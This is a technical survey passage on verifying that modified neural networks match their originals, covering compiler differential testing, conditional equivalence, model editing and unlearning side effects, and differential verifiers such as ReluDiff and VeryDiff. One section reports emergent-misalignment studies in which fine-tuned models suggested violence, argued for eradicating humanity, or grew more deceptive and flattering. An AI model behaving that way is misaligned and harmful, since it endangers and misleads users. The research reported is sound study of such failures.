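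YARPGen, the generator from Livinskii and colleagues, avoids the wrappers by tracking the value of every variable as it writes the program, so it can replace an addition that would overflow with a subtraction. It also changes its probabilities from one program to the next. For example, it might store 85% of the variables as single bytes in one program and only 3% in the next. Over two years, YARPGen found more than 220 new bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler, all of which earlier random testing had missed.

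A test generator can stop finding bugs while some remain, for two reasons. Some bugs are so rare that finding them would take an impractical number of tests, as Groce and Regehr explain in a blog post on saturation. Others appear only in kinds of programs that the generator cannot produce, so running it longer will not reveal them. A long run without failures therefore doesn't show whether the compiler is correct or which kind of bug remains.

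In a blog post, Regehr (2026) describes using YARPGen to test a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. In an early test by someone else, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, fix each bug he found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and another 200,000 from Csmith revealed no further miscompilations. He still thinks the compiler "undoubtedly contains more" basic bugs in parts of C that neither tool generates.

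### Compiler testing with AI

Language models have made new generators much easier to build. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) had a model write small pieces of valid code, which an ordinary program then combined into large tests. They found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, nearly half of them miscompilations. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in the same two compilers from 72 hours of testing, but only 48 of them came from programs that compile, and a program that does not compile has no output to compare.

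In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) had AI agents write a fuzzer (a random testing tool) for ptxas, Nvidia's low-level compiler for graphics chips. Within three days it had found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80, though some of these failures probably share a cause. Lebar could not fix Nvidia's closed-source compiler, so the agents had to keep changing the fuzzer to avoid bugs it had already found. Lebar's fuzzers for ptxas and for LLVM's AMD graphics compiler then found bugs more slowly, as older generators had.

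Lebar next asked agents to read LLVM's source code for mistakes. In the AMD part, they reported a plausible bug every four minutes, when the fuzzer was taking hours to find one. The agents were sometimes wrong, and their bugs were less serious on average. But in one very serious bug, LLVM could split a memory write that must happen all at once into two, which would corrupt data only occasionally and be very hard to catch by running programs. The search cost more than $10,000 in a few hours.

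Mature compilers still contain bugs that affect ordinary users. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) collects 88 miscompilation bugs that Rust programs can trigger. Users and developers reported them between July 2022 and September 2026, the most recent only weeks before the paper appeared.

### What neural networks lack

Differential testing applies most directly to recompiled models, because the copy should perform the same computation as the original. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) tests PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, this way. A language model writes small PyTorch programs based on the causes of known bugs, and the researchers run each program with and without PyTorch's compiler.

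Even here, testers often can't require exact agreement. Csmith compares checksums, which usually differ if even the last digit of one number changes. This works for whole numbers, but neural networks mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which store a limited number of digits, so a harmless reordering of a sum can change the checksum. Csmith left floating-point numbers out, and Le and colleagues left them to future work because they first needed a definition of equivalence. YARPGen supports them experimentally, but only with values between 0.5 and 1, short chains of operations and a tolerance in place of exact equality. A deep network chains together far more operations. The tolerance has to be loose enough to allow harmless rounding but tight enough to catch real faults.

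Quantised and pruned copies are further from these conditions, because they are expected to differ slightly. A disagreement between compilers usually points to a specific mistake that someone can fix before testing continues. But most of the changed answers in Rane's 8-bit copy of ResNet 50 were probably not caused by separate mistakes. A checker could quantise one layer at a time, much as compiler testers skip one optimisation at a time, but if small errors from many layers add up, no single layer will be responsible.

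Neural networks also lack a clear definition of a valid input. The C standard defines which programs have a definite meaning, and tools can detect many violations. An image classifier accepts any grid of pixels and a language model any sequence of tokens, so some disagreements will occur on meaningless inputs. The developer could wait until the models disagree on an input before checking whether it is valid, as Even-Mendoza's modified Csmith does with programs, but would still need a rule for deciding which disagreements to count.

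Undefined behaviour in compilers, much like the declared region D for a modified model, marks the inputs on which two results may differ without either being wrong. Compiler testers get that boundary from a published standard, but the developer of a modified network has to define it precisely enough for a program to tell whether an input is in D.

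## Stating which changes are declared

Most edits to software are meant to change what it does. After a programmer fixes a bug, the old and new versions must give different outputs on the inputs that triggered it, so a check for agreement on every input will always fail. In *Conditional equivalence*, Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010) proposed requiring the two versions to agree only on a stated subset of the inputs. Developers of modified neural networks need a similar requirement.

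### Programs that should differ on some inputs

Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *Mutual Summaries*, give the example of a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions. The new version takes an extra setting, isU, which switches it to unsigned arithmetic. The two versions should match whenever that setting is off:

(x₁ = x₂ and not isU) ⇒ result₁ = result₂

A *mutual summary* is any formula that links the inputs and results of two procedures, and it need not require the results to be equal. In another of their examples, the old procedure adds x to a running total at each step and the new one adds 2x. If x is never negative and the new total starts at least as high as the old one, the new total must also finish at least as high. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) call this *relational equivalence* in *Automating Regression Verification*, meaning that the results differ in a formally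 specified way.

Felsing and colleagues observe that the effort of such a proof depends mainly on how much the programs differ, not on their size. They compare two functions that add up the numbers from 1 to n. The first, g₁(n), adds each number after the recursive call returns, while the second, g₂(n, s), carries a running total s. A solver found the relationship g₁(n) + s = g₂(n, s) in about three seconds, without having to derive the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum.

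Tools can sometimes automatically find the conditions under which two versions of a program agree. Kawaguchi and colleagues include a procedure that searches for such conditions. Beyer, Jakobs and Lemberger, in *Difference Verification with Conditions*, compare the two program texts and mark the runs that never reach an edited line. If a program branches on whether a is negative and the programmer edits only the branch for non-negative a, every run with a negative a is unchanged. The method doesn't help when the edit is at the start of the program, because every run reaches it.

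Every input to a neural network passes through the same layers, so changing one early weight can affect almost any output. It is therefore usually hard to tell from the edit alone where behaviour should change, and someone has to write down the declared changes, D.

### Change orders in chip design

Chip designers change the reference itself when they make an *engineering change order*, a late correction that keeps as much of the finished design as possible. *Engineering Change Order for Combinational and Sequential Design Rectification*, by Jiang, Kravets and Lee, describes tools that start from an updated specification and generate a small patch to make the old circuit equivalent to a new golden (reference) circuit. Because the new reference already includes the change, designers don't need to declare a region.

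Engineers can also compare the design before and after the change. The comparison tool described in Siemens' *The Many Flavors of Equivalence Checking* finds every difference at the outputs, and the engineers confirm that these are the differences they wanted "and nothing more". Siemens, which sells the tool, says this takes a few hours to a day, while rerunning all the simulations takes several days to a week. Customers still run the simulations afterwards.

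The developer of a neural network can rarely update the reference, because that would require a second trusted model that already has the change. They can still compare the model before and after the change if someone has described the intended differences precisely enough to recognise them.

### Two conditions for a modified model

A specification for a modified model needs one condition for inputs outside D and one for inputs inside it:

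- **Outside D:** distance(f(x), g(x)) ≤ ε
- **Inside D:** R(x, f(x), g(x)) holds

Here ε is the tolerance and R is a stated relation between the input and the two outputs. If the developer wants to correct a misreading of a stop sign, R could be "g outputs stop sign". For a removed capability, R could be "g outputs a refusal". If the copy's output may change but does not have to, R can be true of every pair of outputs.

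The toy networks f(x) = max(0, 2.3x + 1) and g(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) satisfy such a specification when D is all x above 1, ε is 0.3, and R is g(x) ≤ f(x). Outside D, the gap between f and g is at most 0.3 for x between 0 and 1, and at most about 0.13 for negative x. Inside D, g(x) is always less than f(x).

The miter needs only a small addition to check the first condition. A *masked miter* outputs 1 when the models disagree and the input is outside D:

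m = [x is not in D] AND [distance(f(x), g(x)) > ε]

Let a AND (b OR c) be the reference. The faulty copy from the earlier circuit example, a AND (b XOR c), differs from it only at a = b = c = 1. But suppose an engineer had ordered the output to be 0 whenever b and c are both 1. D is then the two inputs with b = c = 1, and the masked miter is

m = NOT (b AND c) AND {[a AND (b OR c)] XOR [a AND (b XOR c)]}

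This is never 1, because the reference and the copy disagree only inside D. A second circuit, (b AND c) AND copy output, checks that the copy outputs 0 whenever b and c are both 1, as required, and it is never 1 either. If the engineer had built a AND b AND NOT c by mistake, that circuit would also pass the second check, because it outputs 0 whenever b and c are both 1. But on a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the reference outputs 1 and the mistaken copy outputs 0, so the masked miter detects the unintended edit.

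The mask adds only a few clauses for the solver, but it can make the proof harder to find. In this example, b OR c equals b XOR c only outside D. A SAT sweeping tool will not merge them if it compares them on all inputs, but it could if it compares them only on inputs outside D. Baumgartner, Mony and Case (2009) describe conditionally equivalent designs as notoriously difficult for automated tools that check circuits with memory, because the designs may have no internal equivalences for the tools to use.

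### How close the outputs must be

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, review two definitions of agreement between networks f and g on a set of inputs. *ε-equivalence*, which suits networks that predict quantities, requires ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in the set, where ‖·‖ is a chosen measure of size, such as the largest difference in any single output. *Top-1 equivalence*, which suits classifiers, requires both networks to rank the same class highest for every x in the set.

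Neither definition implies the other. The table shows two invented cases, each for a single photograph, with ε = 0.02 and the largest difference as the measure.

| f: retriever, spaniel | g: retriever, spaniel | Largest difference | ε-equivalence | Top-1 equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, 0.12 | 0.13, 0.135 | 0.015 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.90, 0.06 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.30 | Fails | Holds |

However, ε-equivalence does guarantee the same top class if f's margin is at least 2ε, because the leading probability falls by less than ε and any rival's rises by less than ε. The margin in the first case is 0.02, half of what the guarantee requires. Confidence-based equivalence is a compromise that requires the same top class only where the reference is sufficiently confident.

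For a language model, the outputs to compare are probabilities for the next token, and total variation is a natural distance. The condition outside D becomes

TV( f(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), g(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ≤ ε

for every prompt x outside D and every possible beginning of an answer, y₁…yₜ₋₁. Total variation has a useful meaning here, because it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that f and g give to any set of outcomes. If it is 0.01, no set of next tokens is more than one percentage point likelier under one model than under the other.

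Small differences can accumulate over a long answer. If the two models' next-token distributions differ by at most ε in total variation after any shared beginning, their random choices can be paired so that they pick different next tokens with probability at most ε. They then write the same T tokens with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so the total variation between whole answers is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, this bound is 0.87, which rules out very little. Lowering it to 0.01 takes a tolerance of about 0.00005 per token. Anyone declaring a tolerance therefore has to specify whether it applies to each token or to the whole answer.

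Model-editing researchers often use other distances. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures how far the whole list of logits moves and how much the log-probability of the original answer changes. Both measures can mislead. Adding 0.1 to each of 50,000 logits moves the list by a Euclidean distance of about 22 but leaves every probability the same, and the original answer's probability can stay constant while the probabilities of other answers change.

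### Why a change needs room

Suppose a copy has to differ from the reference by at least c at some point in D, and by no more than ε everywhere outside. Networks built from ReLUs are continuous, so the difference cannot jump at the boundary. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L × r. Let h = f − g have Lipschitz constant L. Take a point x inside D where |h(x)| ≥ c, and any point y outside D, where |h(y)| ≤ ε. Then

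c − ε ≤ |h(x)| − |h(y)| ≤ |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

So x lies at least (c − ε)/L from every point outside D, and therefore at least that far from the boundary. With c = 1, ε = 0.1 and L = 10, this lower bound is 0.09.

The *transition band* is the region between the boundary and that depth, where the change can only be partial. If D is an interval narrower than 0.18, no point in it is deep enough, and no copy with this L can meet both conditions. The developer could widen D, loosen ε, or write R so that it requires the full change only at depths of 0.09 or more and allows a partial change nearer the boundary.

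This calculation gives a minimum width, and a trained copy may change gradually over a much wider band. For deep networks, the provable values of L are often very large, which makes the guaranteed width tiny. Text prompts are separate points, so they have no boundary in the same sense, but a language model converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer, and the inequality applies to those lists. In this example, if two prompts have lists less than 0.09 apart, the copy cannot change fully on one and stay within ε on the other.

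### An edited fact

Suppose an invented company, Norvia Foods, moves its head office from Oslo to Bergen, and a developer edits a language model to match. To decide what belongs in D, the developer has to consider more than the obvious question of where the head office is.

| Prompt | In D? | What g should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is Norvia's head office? | Yes | Bergen |
| Which city does Norvia run its business from? | Yes, as a paraphrase | Bergen |
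| Is Norvia's head office in Norway's capital? | Yes, as a consequence | No |
| Which food companies have head offices in Oslo? | Yes, as a consequence | The same list without Norvia |
| Where was Norvia's head office in 2015? | No | Oslo, as before |
| Who founded Norvia? | No | As before |
| Should someone who lives in Oslo apply for a job at Norvia? | Unclear | Depends on how much the location matters |

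No published standard settles the last row. The developer knows what the edit was for and will normally draft D. The people who rely on the copy should also have a say, because they have more reason to keep D small. Both need to agree on D before anyone runs the comparison. Otherwise the developer can turn each counterexample into a declared change by expanding D to include it.

The check also needs a program that decides whether a prompt is in D. A rule that looks for the word "Norvia" would wrongly include the question about the founder and miss the one about companies in Oslo. A language model can make finer distinctions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had to remove test questions on the subject of each model's fine-tuning. They had GPT-5 sort the questions into 15 subjects, settled uncertain cases by majority vote and reviewed every label by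 hand. If the classifier wrongly places a prompt in D, the check can miss an undeclared difference.

A region that is too broad has the same effect on a larger scale. If D were "all questions about Norwegian companies" and R required only that head-office questions about Norvia get the answer Bergen, the copy could invent profit figures for every company in Norway and still pass. If D contained every input and R accepted any output, even a copy that produced random text would pass. It helps to report the share of ordinary prompts that D excludes from the comparison. If D is too narrow, the check can reject correct changes. For example, if D contains only the exact sentence used for the edit, a correct answer to a paraphrase counts as an undeclared difference.

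### What editing and unlearning change elsewhere

Current editing methods often miss part of D. The RippleEdits benchmark, by Cohen and colleagues, has questions about facts that should change with an edit and facts that should not. Methods that alter weights scored below 50% on the facts that should change, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025).

They also disturb facts outside D. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 100 RippleEdits edits on several models. On questions about the edited subject's other facts, such as who founded Norvia, accuracy was 41 to 65% for conventional language models and 51 to 73% for models that fill in text in any order. These scores cover only the edits that took hold, between 18 and 99 per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

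Side effects can reach facts with no obvious connection to the edit, but they are partly predictable. Baser and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal activations were for pairs of facts, then edited one fact in each pair. They tested five editing methods on three models, with 1,000 pairs for each model. The other fact's logits tended to move more when the activations had been more similar before the edit, with a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.92. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of movements, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for random pairs.

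*Unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, shows a similar pattern. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages and had models unlearn one set at a time. They measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model finds a text harder to predict. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with the crudest of their three methods, which trains the model to predict the passages badly. The perplexity figures come from the run in which they also tested multiple-choice accuracy.

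| Text tested | Perplexity, relative to the original | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The passages to forget | 4.97 times | −9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.49 times | −3.6 points |
| Passages on other topics | 2.31 times | −2.9 points |

The other two methods did far less damage, but they also changed the target less, raising its perplexity by no more than 65%. In every combination of model and method, the average effect was largest on the target and smallest on other topics.

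Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) traced this decline in more detail in *RippleBench*, using 352,961 questions at increasing distances from topics related to biological weapons. All eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy most near the target, and all caused some loss on distant topics. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance for some methods but stayed low throughout for two. Earlier evaluations of the same methods had reported minimal loss on a general-knowledge test.

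They also found a failure inside the intended region, where the models did much worse on the original test questions than on new questions about the same subjects. If a developer had defined D as the original questions, the copy would appear to have lost the knowledge, even though it could still answer when asked differently. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that removal can succeed for one form of a question and fail for another with the same meaning.

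### A narrow change that spread

A more surprising side effect appeared when Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues and colleagues, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. If a developer had declared D as requests for code and R as permission to write insecure code, all of these answers would have been undeclared differences.

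Later studies have reproduced the effect with other training data:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested copies fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data with 168 prompts outside the training subject. Between 26.8 and 34.5% of their answers were misaligned.
- Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

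A single overall rate doesn't show which behaviours changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Copies with almost the same overall rate of these behaviours could differ substantially in which ones had become more common. When the researchers trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, the effect almost disappeared, so the answers, not the prompts, were responsible.

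The spread is uneven, much as it is for unlearning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned copy's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper uses the best-performing layer and shows averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship for a single prompt may be weaker. Still, a checker can use this distance before fine-tuning to choose which prompts outside D to test first. This approach misses prompts that nobody thinks to write, which is one reason for methods that look for unexpected changes and describe them.

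The size of the effect also depends on details that a declaration would probably leave out. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, models became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

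Nobody can reliably keep such a change inside D. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a copy that learned the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment elsewhere. The paper also cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the broad change more easily than the narrow one. Broad misalignment may not require harmful training data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, the lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some.

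## Proving that two neural networks agree

For small networks, a verifier can prove that f and g stay within ε of each other throughout a region of inputs. The region is usually a *box*, which sets a minimum and a maximum for each input number. If D has simple limits, such as all speeds above 600 knots, a few boxes cover everything outside D, and the verifier can check them one at a time. Such limits can't describe a set like "photographs of stop signs in the rain". The experiments below have no declared changes, so D is empty and the two networks must agree throughout each box.

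### Joining the networks into one

The direct approach combines the two networks into a *product network*, which works like a miter but subtracts one output from the other instead of testing whether they are equal. An ordinary single-network verifier then has to show that the difference stays between −ε and ε.

Take f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) and g(x) = 3·ReLU(0.98x), with x between −1 and 1. For negative x, both output 0. For positive x, f − g is 0.06x, so the true difference lies between 0 and 0.06.

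The crude verifier from the first section bounds each network's output separately. It computes a range of 0 to 3 for f and 0 to 2.94 for g, so it bounds f − g between −2.94 and 3. The lower bound combines f's output at x = 0 with g's output at x = 1, although the two networks always receive the same x.

Cutting the box into smaller pieces helps, but slowly. To prove that the difference stays within 0.1, this verifier would have to cut the range from 0 to 1 into 74 equal pieces. For a network with five inputs, cutting each input's range this finely would give the verifier about 2.2 billion boxes to check.

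Better verifiers keep a formula for each value instead of a plain range. A *zonotope* is a set of such formulas, each consisting of a constant plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. Adding and scaling these formulas is exact, but a ReLU is not a straight line, so the verifier replaces it with a sloping strip that contains it. The width of the strip becomes a new unknown:

- ReLU(x) becomes 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25u
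- ReLU(0.98x) becomes 0.245 + 0.49x + 0.245v

Both u and v can be anything from −1 to 1. Three times the difference is 0.015 + 0.03x + 0.75u − 0.735v, which ranges from −1.5 to 1.53. The x terms nearly cancel because both formulas use the same x, but the error terms don't cancel because the verifier lets u and v vary independently, even though the two strips have almost the same error at any given x. In a deep network, later layers multiply these errors and add more.

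Even if g were an exact copy of f and the x terms cancelled completely, the bound would still be −1.5 to 1.5. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) joined a network to a copy of itself and tested two leading verifiers of the time. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly cannot prove the two equal however long it runs. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved them equal in under a second.

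### Tracking the difference

ReluDiff introduced *differential verification* for neural networks. It pairs each neuron in f with the matching neuron in g and bounds the difference between them, layer by layer. It also keeps the range of each neuron, because updating the difference requires it.

Suppose a connection has weight w in f and w′ in g, and carries the values a and a′. Adding and subtracting w·a′ gives

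w·a − w′·a′ = w·(a − a′) + (w − w′)·a′

The first term is the old difference multiplied by f's weight, and the second is the difference in weights multiplied by g's activation. The verifier sums both terms over all of a neuron's incoming connections and adds any difference between the two neurons' biases.

In the example, both networks receive the same x, so the difference starts at 0. The first weights are 1 and 0.98, so the difference becomes 0.02x, which lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The ReLU leaves those limits unchanged, as explained below. The last weight is 3 in both networks, so the final bound is −0.06 to 0.06. This is twice as wide as the true range, but about 50 times narrower than the bound from computing each network's range separately.

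If compression had also changed g's last weight from 3 to 2.9, the second term would add 0.1 times g's activation, which lies between 0 and 0.98. The bound would become −0.06 to 0.158, and the true range would be 0 to 0.158.

The rule for a ReLU depends on the inputs that the two neurons can receive. A neuron is *on* if its input is always positive, *off* if it is always negative, and *unstable* if it could be either. That makes nine combinations:

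| Neuron in f | Neuron in g | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | On | Same as before |
| On | Off | f's value |
| Off | On | Minus g's value |
| Unstable | Off | f's approximated ReLU output |
| Off | Unstable | Minus g's approximated ReLU output |
| Unstable | On | Old difference, plus a correction for negative inputs to f's neuron |
| On | Unstable | Old difference, plus a correction for negative inputs to g's neuron |
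| Unstable | Unstable | Between 0 and the old difference |

The last rule holds because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. In this example, the difference therefore stays between −0.02 and 0.02. Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tight upper limit when they submitted their paper, so the published algorithm uses a looser one.

The bound is still loose because the neurons may be on or off, and splitting the box at x = 0 removes this uncertainty. Both neurons are off for x between −1 and 0, so the difference is 0, and both are on for x between 0 and 1, so the difference is exactly 0.06x. Together, the two halves give the true range of 0 to 0.06. The same split does not help the crude verifier, whose bound on the upper half is still −2.94 to 3.

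With many inputs, the verifier has to choose which one to split. ReluVal splits the input with the most influence on the output, while ReluDiff splits the one it estimates has the largest effect on the *difference* between the outputs. The two methods can pick different inputs, because a feature that strongly affects both networks may have the same weights in each. On one group of 42 problems, ReluVal examined more than 66 million pieces and ReluDiff about 66,000.

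Paulsen and colleagues copied 49 networks, cutting the weights from 32 bits to 16, and set 842 problems that each required proving that a copy agreed with its original. ReluDiff proved 745, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413. The largest network classifies handwritten digits and has four layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4 million weights. On this network, ReluDiff proved all 100 problems in which three pixels of an image could take any value, but only 22 of the 100 in which every pixel could vary by 3 of its 255 brightness levels.

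### Keeping more of the formula

ReluDiff loses information at unstable neurons, where it often replaces a formula with two numbers. A few months later, *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) made two improvements. It bounds the difference after a ReLU with sloping planes, which preserve some of the difference's dependence on the input. It also gives the difference at some hidden neurons its own symbol, so that when the difference reaches the output by two routes with opposite signs, its error can partly cancel.

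Their running example compares a network with two inputs and two small hidden layers to a copy with every weight rounded to a whole number. The table shows each method's bound on g − f.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate formulas for f and g | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, planes and new symbols | −1.65 | 1.18 |

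Most of the improvement comes from simply tracking the difference between the two networks. Each new symbol takes extra computation, and adding one for every unstable neuron can make the results worse, so NeuroDiff adds them for only some of those neurons.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, combined difference tracking with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. It carries three zonotopes through the layers, all using the same input variables: one for f, one for g and a *differential zonotope* for f − g. For the pair of unstable neurons in the example, the differential zonotope becomes 0.01x + 0.01u, and the last layer turns this into 0.03x + 0.03u. The bound is again −0.06 to 0.06, but the formula also shows that the difference cannot be positive at x = −1 or negative at x = 1. The differential zonotope has one small error term, whereas the separate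 zonotopes had two large ones, 0.75u and −0.735v.

For two identical networks, the differential zonotope stays at exactly 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through this case before applying the method to a single network that receives two slightly different inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the same single-network problem in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. When their bound is too loose, they split the problem by whether the difference at a pair of neurons is positive or negative, instead of by whether one neuron is on or off. On 817 problems, this solved more and took less time than splitting on single neurons. The same kind of split might help with two different networks, but they did not test that.

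All these rules depend on pairing neurons, so f and g need the same number of layers. If pruning has made a layer narrower, the verifier can fill the gaps with neurons whose weights are 0. Quantising and fine-tuning normally don't change the structure. But a copy that has lost whole layers, or a smaller network trained to imitate f, has no obvious pairing with f. The product network still works in these cases, but its bounds are loose.

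### How much VeryDiff can prove

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, the fastest tool in the 2024 international competition for neural network verifiers. They gave α,β-CROWN the product network. The comparison covers three applications:

- **Collision avoidance.** The networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, using five inputs such as distance and speed. The copies had lost 5 to 30% of their neurons, and ε was 0.05.
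- **Digits.** One network with two layers of 100 neurons reads handwritten digits, and its copy had lost 5% of its neurons. The boxes surround 100 test images. Either every pixel can vary by 3 to 6 brightness levels, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels can take any value. ε was 1.0, on scores that typically run from −10 to 10.
- **Particle jets.** Small networks sort the debris of collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. The copies had lost 10 to 50% of their neurons and then had some further training. Here the property was δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same label only where the reference is confident.

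| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs, VeryDiff | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, VeryDiff | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 306 | 150 | 121 | 153 | 150 |
| Digits | 701 | 352 | 175 | 62 | 110 |
| Particle jets | 1,600 | 77 | 18 | 1,427 | Not reported |

VeryDiff left only 3 of the collision-avoidance problems undecided. On the digit problems it proved twice as many as α,β-CROWN, but it found little more than half as many counterexamples and left 287 problems undecided. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples because it tries attacks, which search for an input that breaks the property. A developer could therefore run an attack first, then try to prove the cases where it finds no counterexample.

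Every tool ran on a single processor core, with a limit of two minutes for each collision-avoidance or digit problem and ten for each jet problem. This puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because it can normally use a graphics processor. On digit problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 500 times as fast. But α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend 80% of its time tightening the bounds on individual neurons, and Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup may be exaggerated. They consider the number of problems solved a fairer measure.

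Without the differential zonotope, which tracks the difference between the two networks, VeryDiff proved 149 collision-avoidance problems instead of 150, but only 23 digit problems instead of 352. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting the input box many times. A digit image has 784 pixels, which is far too many dimensions to split this way.

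Tracking still helped after heavier changes. When the researchers removed 21% or 51% of the weights of digit-recognition networks and trained them further, VeryDiff proved 484 problems with tracking and 106 without. About three-quarters of the 3,200 problems in that test remained undecided. On networks that classify grains of rice, tracking gave the largest speedups when the weights of f and g were close. The method therefore suits a lightly modified copy better than an extensively retrained one.

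Verifiers can be wrong. Marabou, another general verifier, reported 13 counterexamples on digit problems that all the other tools had proved. Rerunning the two networks on the reported inputs exposes false alarms like these, but a false proof would be harder to notice.

### Why labels need a margin

Tracking the difference between two networks makes VeryDiff slightly worse at checking Top-1 equivalence, even though networks with close outputs usually choose the same label. On 1,199 digit problems, it proved equivalence for 885 with the differential zonotope and 895 without, and found 53 counterexamples with it and 74 without. The extra calculation takes time that the verifier could have spent splitting the box.

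Suppose a verifier has proved that the lead of one class over another never differs by more than 0.1 between networks f and g. Top-1 equivalence requires g to give the same class the higher score wherever f's lead is at least 0. Where f's lead is 0.05, g's could be −0.05, so the bound doesn't prove equivalence. A bound of 0.01 has the same problem where f's lead is 0.005. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits all differential verification, whatever kind of formula it uses.

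Top-1 equivalence also usually does not hold throughout a large region, because pruning almost always shifts the boundary between two classes a little, and the networks disagree on every input between the old boundary and the new one.

*δ-Top-1 equivalence* requires g to choose f's top class only where f gives that class a probability of at least δ, with δ at least 0.5. This makes equivalence somewhat easier to prove, because f's lead has to be large while g's only has to be positive.

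The size of the lead follows from the definition of softmax. Let z₁, …, zₙ be f's logits and let class i have a probability of at least δ:

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)) ≥ δ

Multiply both sides by the sum and move the class i terms to the left. This leaves (1 − δ)·e^(zᵢ) on the left and δ times the sum of all the other exponentials on the right. Every exponential is positive, so the inequality still holds if the right-hand side keeps only one rival class j:

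(1 − δ)·e^(zᵢ) ≥ δ·e^(zⱼ)

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, f's top class leads every other class by at least ln 9, or about 2.20. For δ = 0.99, it leads by at least 4.60. If the verifier shows that f's and g's leads always differ by less than this threshold, g must choose the same class. At δ = 0.5, the threshold is 0, and the problem is as hard as ordinary Top-1 equivalence.

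In the digit results, ε = 1, so a lead of 2ε = 2 in the reference's scores guarantees the same label. The formula ln(δ/(1 − δ)) equals 2 when δ is about 0.88, so if those scores feed a softmax, each digit proof guarantees the same label wherever the reference is at least 88% confident.

The threshold is exact for two classes, but with more classes it includes some inputs on which f is less confident than δ. In a five-class network, for example, a lead of ln 9 over each of the other four classes gives a probability of only 9/13, or 69%. Because the verifier checks agreement on more inputs than the definition requires, its proofs remain valid but it can report false counterexamples. It did so at first on 62 of the 1,600 jet problems, and further searching found real counterexamples for 52 of them.

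Real counterexamples were found for 1,427 of the jet problems. Many disagreements were to be expected, because pruning had badly damaged several of the copies, and the accuracy of some had fallen from about 75% to 35%. VeryDiff proved equivalence for 77 of the remaining 173 problems. The boxes were large, reaching up to 3 standard deviations in each input, whereas each digit box covers only the area around a single image. For one lightly pruned copy, VeryDiff proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without difference tracking, it had covered only 19% of the box after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits.

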